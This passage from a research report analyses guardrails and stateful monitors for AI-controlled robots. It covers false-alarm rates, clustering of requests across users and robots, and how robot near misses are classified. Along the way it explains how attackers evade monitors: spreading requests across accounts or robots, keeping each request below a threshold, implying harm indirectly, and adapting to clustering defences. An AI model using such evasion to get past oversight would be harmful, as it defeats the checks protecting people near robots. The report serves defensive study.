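For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in 220,000. A test on 300 safe tasks cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the guardrail flagged nothing, the test would need about 660,000 harmless instructions to show with 95% confidence that *f* was that low.

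The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the attack rate. If one instruction in 1,000 were an attack, nearly 3% of alarms would be real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting this share over a plausible range of attack rates. Tests on software agents show the same pattern. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. At 0.1%, only about one alert in 250 would be true. In *StepShield* (2026), where 8.1% of the test cases were real misbehaviour, about 60% of the best detector's alerts were true.

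People therefore can't review every alarm from a large fleet. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes guardrails that hand control to a person when they detect a hazard. In this example, that would mean 8,350 interruptions a day.

A company can reduce reviewers' workload by grouping identical alarms, since many may come from the same few household requests. It can also alert people only about actions that could cause serious injury, or run a slower second check on each alarm. If that check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, reviewers would face about 84 false alarms a day. But a request that misleads one model may well mislead another, so the second check would probably also dismiss some real attacks.

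### Why the test rates may not transfer

The 1.67% comes from about five blocked tasks out of 300. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%, or 2,500 to 20,000 false alarms a day in the example.

Real users also phrase things differently from test designers. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a chatbot jailbreak detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. When they reset the thresholds on real prompts to allow only 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. No comparable study covers spoken requests to robots, which are shorter and often misheard. Tests can also make a detector look worse than it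 would on ordinary traffic if they include deliberately difficult harmless cases, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out.

Results for the same guardrail can differ sharply between laboratories. In *RoboSafe*'s own tests, planners with the guardrail completed 89% of safe tasks, compared with 11.33% in the October benchmark. Both studies used GPT-4o, the same simulator and tasks from the same collection. But planners without a guardrail completed about 96% of safe tasks in one study and 65% in the other, so something besides the guardrail differed between the studies. An operator should test the guardrail on its own robots before relying on either figure.

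Trials on real robots have been too small to show how reliable guardrails are. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot with 35 harmful requests and ten safe ones, and it made no mistakes. But a guardrail that wrongly blocks a quarter of safe requests would still allow all ten about one time in 18.

Detection also depends on the kind of attack. Karne and Balaji attached harmful reasons to ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen, for example asking a robot to turn on the stove because the cat always jumps onto it and needs to learn not to. When the request only implied the harm, in up to 95% of runs the robot completed the task and the text guardrail raised no flag. People recognised the harmful intent in 82% of these requests, so most were not too ambiguous to judge.

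### Tuned to block or tuned to log

Many guardrails produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which something happens. If *p* is the probability that a request is dangerous, intervening makes sense when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*,

where *H* is the harm that the intervention prevents and *c* is the cost of intervening wrongly. A wrong block costs the user a task, and may leave a robot standing in a doorway with a hot pan. A wrong log entry costs some storage, some privacy and perhaps a minute of a reviewer's time. Logging therefore usually justifies a lower threshold, although *H* is smaller too, because a log entry can only help to prevent later harm.

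Karne and Balaji adjusted the flagging threshold of WildGuard, a text guardrail, using 71 harmless robot instructions. At a threshold that flagged one of the 71, the robot still completed 58% of the implied-harm runs without a flag. At a lower threshold that flagged seven, that fell to 13%. Flagging a tenth of harmless requests would be intolerable if each flag stopped the robot, but a computer can store all the flagged requests and people can read a selection. These rates rest on very few harmless examples, so an operator would have to set its own thresholds.

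Blocking a whole instruction loses useful work when the instruction mixes good and bad requests. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 long instructions, most of which combined useful chores with one dangerous step. RoboGuard and SafePlan handled fewer than 20% correctly because they accepted or rejected each instruction as a whole. A system that removed the dangerous step and planned the rest handled 83.51% correctly. This approach also makes the log more useful, since each entry can include the step that caused the block.

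An operator can also log a flag silently, so the robot carries on and the user notices nothing. This denies probers feedback that could help them. When Taheri and colleagues let an automated attacker see each guardrail's internal decisions and reasoning, successful attacks rose from 5.71% to 10% for RoboGuard and from 2.86% to 8.57% for SafePlan. A person talking to a robot sees much less. In Ravichandran and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who could see only RoboGuard's inputs and outputs succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for one who had prepared without it, so hiding a plain refusal may gain little.

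Logging a request silently can do much more harm, because the robot carries it out and may have poured the oil before anyone reads the log. Silent logging is defensible only if the worst outcome is minor or an independent safety function would prevent the injury. It also leaves honest users unaware that the system has misunderstood them, so they can't correct it.

A log of flags, silent or not, doesn't include the attacks the guardrail missed. In the example fleet, the guardrail misses two or three attacks a day among nearly half a million unflagged instructions, so a random sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain none. To measure the bypass rate in service, the operator has to have registered testers send known attacks, with the robot's motors disabled or people well out of reach, and count how many the guardrail misses.

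## Linking instructions across time, users and robots

A stateful monitor stores earlier inputs, or a summary of them, and evaluates related ones together. This could reveal some attacks that a guardrail misses. A stateless monitor gives a request the same verdict no matter how many similar requests came before it.

### Why single verdicts miss a search

Suppose a guardrail scores each request for danger from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at 0.7 or above. Somebody who sends forty requests that each score 0.4 is never blocked, and can learn something from each response. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block these requests, but also every harmless request that scores 0.4 or above.

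A monitor meant to react to persistence has to add up evidence across turns rather than average the scores. Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that if every turn of a conversation gets the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however long the conversation is. Twenty mildly suspicious turns would then get the same average score as one.

An attacker can also hide requests by spreading them over a fleet. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack on many software agents at once, in which each agent's dashboard shows violations in 1% of requests, which looks like background noise. The same could happen with robots. In the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, each robot receives 50 instructions a day. If the robots normally refuse 1% of them, the fleet has about 5,000 refusals a day. If an attacker then provokes one extra refusal on each of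 300 robots, no single log looks odd, because about 39% of robots have at least one refusal on any normal day. But the fleet's total rises to about 5,300, and if refusals were independent, chance would produce a total that high less than once in 50,000 days.

Real refusals aren't independent, because a software update can change the refusal rate on every robot overnight. A jump in the total number of refusals therefore shows only that something has changed. To find the cause, the monitor has to link particular requests to each other.

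### From images to language

Researchers first built stateful detectors for image classifiers, where an attack is little more than a search. The attacker alters a picture slightly, sends it to the classifier, notes the label it returns and alters the picture again, until the classifier mislabels a picture that looks unchanged to a person.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored each user's recent pictures as vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that similar pictures lie close together. Their detector measured the average distance from each new picture to the 50 nearest ones from the same user and flagged the new picture if that distance was too small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

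Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one needed 325,200 queries on average and set off the detector 6,377 times, and the other needed 14,720 queries and set it off 288 times. If the company closes an account at each detection, even the second attack uses up almost 300 accounts. The detector could not catch an attacker who did the searching on a different model and sent only the finished picture.

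Attackers can switch accounts, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each picture with recent pictures from all users. The system stores short fingerprints that are hard to turn back into the original pictures. It detected most kinds of attack within two to six queries and flagged more than 90% of the queries in those attacks, while the 2019 detector flagged under 2%.

Both systems rely on ordinary users seldom sending near-identical pictures. That assumption fails for spoken requests, because thousands of people may ask a robot to bring a pan. A prober can also reword a request until hardly any of the words are the same. A monitor for language therefore has to compare meanings, then determine whether a group of similar requests is dangerous or just popular.

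### How the online monitor works

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) presents a monitor of this kind for software agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks. The monitor is meant to catch attacks in which one model splits a hacking task into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and gives each job to an agent under a different account. It is "online", meaning that it works while requests are arriving, and it handles each request in five steps.

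1. **Score the input.** A stateless monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Turn it into a vector.** An embedding model converts the same text into a vector *e*. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Join or open a cluster.** Each existing cluster *j* has a centre *c*ⱼ, which summarises the vectors in it. The monitor finds the cluster with the highest similarity ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩. If that similarity reaches a threshold τ, the request joins the cluster and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
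4. **Add up suspicion.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious entries without duplicates. It qualifies for review when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a set total and enough entries are suspicious individually.
5. **Review the cluster.** A language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries, then allows or refuses the request. A request with a high enough score of its own also goes to review.

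Comparing each new request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every stored instruction. The invented robot fleet would have 15 million of those after a month. Few requests reach the fifth step, so an operator could use a stronger model there. Brown and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for the first score and the final review, so the gains they measured came from the extra context.

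The reviewing model has instructions to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one. This makes sense for hackers with many accounts, but in a home, five sessions may simply come from five family members.

### What the tests found

Brown and colleagues mixed 50 distributed attacks into recorded harmless conversations with coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The table compares their monitor with a stateless one at several settings.

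| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Stateless, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor also caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier. In the heavier traffic, the 99th percentile of harmful steps before detection was 25.4, compared with 37.2 for a stateless monitor. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. The other 1% had to wait for the reviewing model, which would be a problem if a robot were already holding a hot pan. The review would need to finish before the robot picked anything up, or be used only for the log.

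Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and about 11 in the heavier, measured at different false positive rates. In the table, both monitors catch fewer attacks when there is more traffic to search, unless the operator accepts more false alarms.

Even in the heavier mix, about one conversation in a hundred was an attack, which is an unusually high share. With 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a 1.47% false positive rate means that about 400 harmless conversations are wrongly refused. Attacks on working robots are probably far rarer, and these tests don't show whether clustering would still help at those lower rates.

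Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor while able to see all its scores and clusters. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack across sessions and accounts. This may matter more for robots than the main result does, because someone trying to get past a refusal is more likely to try variations on one request than to divide a large project among dozens of accounts.

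*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that a clustering monitor stopped standard iterative attacks, but that attackers who adapted to it could defeat it. An operator therefore can't conclude that nobody is probing just because the monitor reports no suspicious clusters.

### One conversation, one account or everybody

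A monitor can also link inputs more narrowly, which is simpler and needs less data. Corll stays within one conversation. His program searches each turn for phrases typical of attacks, such as a claim that an administrator has approved something, and gives each type of phrase a weight. It then calculates

score = *p* + 0.45*m* + 0.15(*n* − 1),

where *p* is the highest score of any turn, *m* is the share of turns with a match and *n* is the number of different types of phrase. It caps the result at 1 and blocks at 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, but here they reach 0.95. A single turn of 0.3 among four reaches only 0.41. Steadily rising scores and near-repeats earn extra points.

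This program caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. But Corll had assembled nearly all of the attacks from known attack phrases. The program caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where people worked towards their goal in innocent language. Someone who asks a robot in plain words to carry a pan a little closer each time would probably get past it too.

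*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a system that compares the meanings of queries within one session to stop people from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions. AdvGuard connects each query to the most similar earlier one and examines the shape of the resulting network. Similarity alone is not enough to identify an attack, because someone editing an essay also sends long runs of similar queries. In mixed traffic, AdvGuard caught 91–100% of attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones.

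AdvGuard analyses a network only after 30 related queries have accumulated, and it clears its history periodically, for example every 24 hours. A chatbot user can send 30 queries within an hour, but a robot that receives 50 instructions a day from a whole household might never get 30 related ones before the reset. A robot monitor would therefore need a lower minimum and a longer memory. The image detector has the same problem because it relies on 50 neighbours.

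A monitor with a longer memory can link separate sessions of one account. Isak and Dressman first measured how much attackers gain from splitting up a task in *Magnet* (August 2026). They tried two harmful tasks on nine models. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over several turns, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

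Their detector examines what the AI produced and leaves aside what the user said about it, because a false explanation is easy to supply. Experts first list the components that each type of harm requires. For each session, a language model marks which components the output contains, giving a row of ones and zeros *v*. The detector merges these rows into an inventory for the account:

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR *v*₃ ...

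Each component counts once, however often it appears, and harmless sessions add nothing. The monitor flags the account when its inventory contains a large enough share of the components needed for any one harm.

On 336 scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. A detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, were 61.0%, 81.8% and 84.0%. Almost all of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. The two cross-session detectors differed by three percentage points in attacks caught, or about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks, which is too few to conclude much from.

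Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker uses only one account, and their detector can find only harms whose components someone has listed. Brown and colleagues cluster requests from all users, which requires neither that assumption nor such a list, but loses the information that two requests came from the same account.

### Five requests to three robots

The example below uses invented requests and numbers to apply a simplified version of the clustering monitor to robots. Robots A, B and C carry pans in a chain of restaurants, and each request comes from a different account. The monitor blocks any single request with a suspicion score of 0.70 or higher. A request joins the nearest cluster if their similarity is at least 0.70. A cluster goes to review when its five highest suspicion scores are each at least 0.20 and total at least 1.50.

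| Request | Robot and day | Suspicion | Similarity to nearest cluster | Cluster total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How near people do you carry a hot pan?" | A, Monday | 0.25 | 0.41 (opens a new one) | 0.25 |
| "Take the pan round behind the cook." | B, Monday | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| "Hold the pan above that chair." | A, Tuesday | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| "Don't slow down for staff when you have the pan." | C, Tuesday | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.30 |
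| "Pass the pan over her shoulder." | B, Wednesday | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.75 |

No request comes near 0.70, and the average is 0.35. A monitor that added up suspicion separately for each robot would reach 0.55 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.40 for C, all well short of the 1.50 threshold. The combined cluster passes it on Wednesday.

The reviewing model then reads all five requests. Judging by their wording, they could come from a group looking for a way to make a robot swing hot oil at somebody, or from five cooks in cramped kitchens who want their pans sooner.

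### Evidence from the room

A robot can supply information that a chatbot lacks, but most of it would have to be stored separately because the model that moves the robot usually keeps no history. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, finds that most VLAs take only the current time step as input. Some newer ones retain several minutes of a task, which helps them finish it but wouldn't link a request made on Monday to one made on Wednesday.

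The people present are one source of evidence. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, the correct response depends on who is asking, so a delivery person should get no household items or information about the residents. A monitor could likewise consider the speaker's role. "Pass the pan over her shoulder" is less worrying from the head chef during a busy service than from a stranger at the counter. Whether "she" is there also matters, because a request to swing a pan over an empty chair may be a rehearsal or innocent.

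A monitor can use an uncertain voice match as evidence of who is speaking without letting it decide whether the robot stops. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) includes a policy under which the robot acts on a spoken command or safety alert only if it matches the registered operator's voice, and otherwise logs it and carries on. The log entry would be useful to a monitor, but the robot would also ignore a customer who shouted that a child was standing behind it.

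Location helps to interpret a cluster. If A, B and C all work in one narrow kitchen, the kitchen itself may explain the five requests. If they work in three cities, the requests may have a common source, such as a video of instructions to try.

The physical result is probably the most informative thing to add. Suppose B refused to go behind the cook, A held the pan over the chair, and a protective stop halted B 40 centimetres from the woman's shoulder. The sequence then includes a refusal, a success and a measurement of how close B came to a person before stopping, which is much of what a prober would want. If B instead carried the pan behind the cook with plenty of room and nobody asked again, the instructions probably came from staff who were just busy.

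The results of separate instructions also accumulate in the room. A lit stove, a pan at the edge of the counter and an open child gate can all be observed there, regardless of who asked for each. Isak and Dressman point out that in the attacks they study, the pieces accumulate in the attacker's possession, so the defender has nothing to inspect. A robot's monitor could keep an inventory of hazardous conditions in each room and flag dangerous combinations. Unlike Magnet's inventory, which only grows, this one would also have to remove conditions that no longer hold, such as when somebody turns the stove off. RoboSafe's check for unfinished steps does something similar within a single task.

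### No test on robots yet

No published study has tested any of these stateful monitors on robots, in a simulator or in service. Chen's and Li's groups worked with images, and the later studies used text. The ideas above about rooms, voices and protective stops are proposals based on how robots work.

Surveys of robot security point to the same gap. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* classifies 15 guardrails by when they act, how they decide, what input they take and whether they ask for a new plan, but it has no category for memory across instructions, sessions or users. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds that existing detectors watch network traffic, sensors or motor control separately, and that no published framework combines weak signals from all three. It gives combining them fairly low priority until the separate detectors improve.

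Results from text may also not carry over unchanged to robots. *SoK* (2026), a review of security and privacy in robots built on foundation models, reports that defences against jailbreaks often come from text-only systems, and that tests of these defences tend to measure refusals and safe-sounding answers instead of physical actions. It concludes that there is not enough evidence that the defences work on robots.

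An operator could start by running the monitor without letting it block anything. The operator could replay a month of old instructions through the clustering steps and count how many harmless clusters reach review. Registered testers could then spread known sequences over several robots and accounts, and the operator could record how many the monitor links and how long it takes. This would cost little and produce the first such figures.

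### Where linking breaks down

*Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, notes that one home robot serves several people, that the strict access controls used in factories may not be practical in a home, and that research on alternatives is limited. If a family of five shares one account, the monitor may link a father's request to heat oil with his daughter's question about what the robot would do if she tickled it, even though neither of them is probing the robot.

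A shared login is therefore poor grounds for suspending anyone. But the monitor can still combine everyone's requests to judge whether a room is becoming dangerous, because the danger from the oil doesn't depend on who asked for it.

A robot that runs its models on board can work offline, and may upload its records only at night, or never. If robot B in the example had no connection until Friday, the central monitor would have only the requests to A and C by Wednesday. Their total is 0.95, so nothing would go to review.

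Each robot can run a small monitor, which would catch repeated attempts on that machine. When the robot reconnects, it can upload scores and vectors with their original timestamps, and the central monitor can update the old clusters. Engineers can then see the pattern, but too late to warn anyone about instructions sent while the robot was offline. Robots that are offline for long periods have to rely on their onboard guardrails and safety functions for protection.

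Common, harmless commands can make a cluster look suspicious if they resemble its other entries. "Bring me the pan" may be similar enough to join the cluster in the example. If it scores 0.02 and the monitor adds up every entry, 75 such requests are enough to reach 1.50. Counting only the five highest scores, each above a minimum, prevents this, but it doesn't help when the scoring model is wrong about a whole type of request. If the model gives 0.40 to every request to carry something hot past a person, normal work in any busy restaurant will produce a suspicious cluster by lunchtime.

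Brown and colleagues had a similar problem when ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false positives. They removed duplicates and ranked the entries by how suspicious they were. For robots, removing duplicates loses information, because the same odd sentence appearing on 40 robots in one day is itself a warning sign. The monitor can keep one copy of the text with a count of robots and dates, and compare that count with what is normal for the site.

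Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens or internet addresses. These are harder to change than a username, but they also reveal more about honest users. They don't help when passers-by speak to a robot in a shopping centre without using an account.

Clustering instructions by meaning still works there, but it can't distinguish one persistent person from five curious ones. It also covers only the operator's own data. If someone tries an instruction on one manufacturer's robot and a variation on a competitor's, each company records only one of the attempts, and neither can link the two unless they share records.

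## What counts as a near miss for a robot

Linked instructions can suggest that somebody is testing a robot, but they don't show how close the robot came to hurting anyone. A count of near misses can show this if there is a clear rule for what counts as one.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) urges employers to investigate close calls as well as injuries. OSHA's *Incident Investigation* describes a close call as an event that might have hurt a worker "if the circumstances had been slightly different". Mississippi State University Extension's *Dawg Tracks Safety Talk* credits OSHA with a narrower definition, in which there is no injury or property damage, but either could easily have happened "given a slight shift in time or position". If a robot narrowly misses a person but wrecks a machine, the event is a close call under the first definition but not the second.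 Neither definition specifies how slight the change has to be.

### Accidents, hazards and routine stops

The table applies the terms to the robot that carries a pan of hot oil.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An unplanned event that causes harm | The robot tips the pan and burns a child's foot |
| Near miss | An unplanned event that causes no harm but easily could have | The oil lands where the child stood a second earlier |
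| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | The pan sits on the edge of the counter |
| Routine protective stop | An automatic halt that works as designed, with room to spare | The arm stops a metre from the child and waits |
| Task completed by unsafe means | The robot reaches its goal in a dangerous way | The pan arrives on time, but travels over the child's head |

A protective stop shows only that a safety function triggered. When a robot is carrying a pan of oil near a child, for example, a stop is evidence of a near miss if it comes only after the pan is within the child's reach, or if the sudden halt makes the oil spill.

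A task completed by unsafe means is easy to overlook because the log records a success. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that unsafe behaviour can persist even when the task nominally succeeds. A robot that swings a pan over an empty chair has a dangerous habit, and the same movement is a near miss if a child is sitting there. In the definition of a near miss, "unplanned" has to mean that the people responsible didn't intend the danger, since the robot's planner may have specified that exact route.

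### The OECD's terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed definitions that cover all AI systems. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as AI hazards.

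A near miss caused by an AI-controlled robot is therefore an AI hazard, but many AI hazards are not near misses. For example, a robot martial-arts show without barriers is an AI hazard even before a robot comes close to hitting anyone. "Plausibly" is also a looser test than "a slight shift in time or position". A company that reported all its AI hazards as near misses would exaggerate how often its robots had nearly hurt someone.

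OSHA uses the word "incident" for everything from a death to a close call, while the OECD reserves it for actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, as an index of "harms or near harms". The same near miss could count as an incident in that database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

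### The two H1 robots

Two H1 humanoids, made by the Chinese company Unitree, thrashed during tests in 2025. The H1 stands about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms.

In May, an H1 humanoid robot hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory began to flail. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, two engineers dodged the blows, and one repositioned the frame and switched the robot off. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, adds that the robot knocked over equipment. Nobody was hurt, but this was a near miss for the engineers because a metal arm could have hit them if they had reacted slightly more slowly. heise online gives a coding error as the probable cause but cites no investigation.

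The July event involved a different H1, owned by the robot-combat company REK. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reports that it swung from a crane until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing technicians. Cix Liv of REK blamed human error, saying the team had run a "full body policy" while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a controller probably depends on pushing against a floor. But nobody had independently verified the clip, some people suspected a publicity stunt, and Liv had asked viewers to make the video go viral to pay for repairs.

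If the clip is genuine, the July event was an accident for the crane and a near miss for the technicians. The OECD's online monitor classes it as an AI incident in *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*. The label is defensible because property damage counts as harm. But the monitor's AI-generated explanation relies mainly on the danger to the technicians and treats the near miss itself as grounds for the label. Under Perset and Aranda's definitions, a near miss alone would be a hazard.

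Fox News puts REK's robot in a factory in China, so it appears to have merged the two events. Anyone who counts near misses from news stories could record them as one event or three.

### The boy in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts movements at an amusement venue in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that no clear barriers separated the robot from the children, and that the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) describes video of him doubling over in pain. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that his parents went to the police.

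The kick hurt him, so this was an accident, even though he escaped serious injury. Mississippi State University Extension defines a near miss as causing no injury, although its examples include minor injuries that could have been worse. Counting the kick as a near miss would make the accident record look better than it is. An operator can class it as an accident and note separately how bad it could have been. If other kicks in the show passed close to other children, those were near misses, but none of these reports mentions any.

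The reports agree about the kick, but little is known about its cause. The robot was probably a Unitree G1, a smaller model than the H1. The database lists both motion control and remote operation among the systems that may have been involved, so a person could have been steering the robot. TVB News' headline calls the kick an "attack", which implies an intention that nobody has shown.

### The robot that kneels

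Agility Robotics introduced its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The company says the robot monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a robot maker says a humanoid working among people has to recognise a person and then power off parts of itself so that it can't endanger them. A two-legged robot is harder to power off safely than an arm bolted to the floor, because it may fall on somebody. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, an earlier Digit kept its motors powered after an emergency stop until it could halt without toppling. Kneeling also helps prevent a fall.

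The robot kneeling in time is a routine safety response, not a near miss. It would be a near miss if the robot knelt so late that its arms could have hit the person, or if it dropped a heavy box beside somebody's foot on the way down. A promotional video shows how the maker wants the robot to behave, but not how often it reacts too late.

### Less clear cases

Small differences in position can separate a near miss from an accident. In September 2026, a humanoid kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). The brief report mentions no injury or damage, which is weak evidence that there was none. If the hand and the remote were both unharmed, this was a near miss. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 copying a person's movements kicked an engineer. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally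 Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classes this as an AI incident because the kick caused physical harm.

A robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. TVB News reports that an elderly woman in Macao went to hospital after a robot startled her. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and her hospital stay makes it hard to say that no harm occurred. Someone judging by distance alone might still call the event a near miss, or not count it at all.

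Robots preparing for events in Beijing in August 2026 lost control, crashed into barriers and broke at the waist, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). These were accidents because they damaged property. Whether they were also near misses for people depends on who stood nearby and whether the barriers would have held, but the entry doesn't cover either point.

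Public reports are a poor basis for counting near misses. The OECD's monitor collects events from news outlets, so an event without a striking video will probably never appear there. heise online notes that reports of robot malfunctions during development rarely reach the public.

### Which facts may change

Much of the disagreement about these cases comes from the words "could have", because almost any event could have hurt someone if enough had been different. A rule for near misses has to specify which facts we may imagine being different, and by how much.

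The obvious facts to vary are where people were and when. Safeguards are more difficult, because if the rule allows a reviewer to imagine that the safety function failed, every routine protective stop becomes a near miss. It is more useful to assume that designed safeguards worked as they actually did, and to vary only what depended on luck or quick reactions. The engineers' dodging in May was not part of any safety design, so a reviewer can fairly ask what would have happened if they had been slower.

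Whether an event counts as a near miss also depends on whether a person could easily have been in the robot's way. If an H1 thrashes in a locked, empty laboratory, no one was close to being hurt, so the event is better classed as a hazard. If a technician had walked out two seconds before the thrashing began, a small change in timing could have put them in danger, so this is better classed as a near miss.

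A time limit and a distance limit can also give different results. In half a second, a person walking at one metre per second covers half a metre, but a robot's foot moving at five metres per second covers two and a half metres. A rule that allows a half-second shift in timing would include many kicks that missed by more than half a metre. Formulas for distance and force can make the limits exact, but someone still has to choose the numbers.

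The threshold for a near miss should depend partly on how bad the harm could have been. OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. An operator might therefore record a near miss when a robot carries a pan of boiling oil within a metre of a child, but record one for a plastic cup only if it passes within ten centimetres.

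The table applies two invented rules to the same events. Under the strict rule, an event is a near miss if it caused no injury or damage but a shift of half a second or half a metre would have injured someone, with the designed safeguards working as they did. Under the loose rule, an event is a near miss if it caused no serious injury but a plausible change, including the failure of a safeguard, could have caused one. The first row is an event reported by heise online, in which a humanoid robot at a Chinese festival moved towards a crowd and security staff pulled it away.

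| Event | Strict rule | Loose rule | Main gap in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival robot, February 2025 | Unclear | Near miss | How close it came to the crowd |
| H1 in the factory, May 2025 | Near miss, if the equipment survived | Near miss | Cause, and any damage |
| H1 at REK, July 2025 | Accident | Near miss | Whether the clip is genuine |
| Boy in Xinjiang, June 2026 | Accident | Near miss | Cause of the kick |
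| Kicked remote, September 2026 | Near miss, if nothing broke and nobody got hurt | Near miss | Any injury or damage |
| Digit 5 kneeling, September 2026 | Routine safety response | Near miss | How often it reacts late |

The loose rule puts all six events in one group, which makes it nearly useless for setting priorities. In a warehouse where robots kneel 500 times a month and react late five times, the loose rule would produce 500 near-miss reports and the strict rule at most five. But the strict rule leaves out the danger to REK's technicians once the crane breaks. Judging each kind of harm separately fixes this, because the July event is then recorded as an accident for property and a near miss for people.

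### Who decides

The company running the robot usually has the best data, but it has a reason to keep the count of near misses low. A worker who jumped out of the way may judge the event more harshly than a manager who watches the video afterwards. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address, so their definitions don't settle which events count as near misses.

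An operator can reduce disputes over what counts as a near miss by writing the rule down before the events happen and giving the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the number of near misses. It should also keep the measurements and images behind each decision, so that an outsider can apply a different rule to the same events. If the operator changes its rule halfway through the year, it has to reclassify the earlier events under the new rule before comparing the two halves.

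### Slow, gentle and dangerous

A more basic objection is that limits on distance, speed and force miss some of the worst things a robot can do. A robot can hand a toddler a kitchen knife from the same distance, and with the same speed and force, as it would a toy.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of danger with pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movements. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained four VLAs only on demonstrations of the safe tasks, then gave them the unsafe instructions in a simulator. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones.

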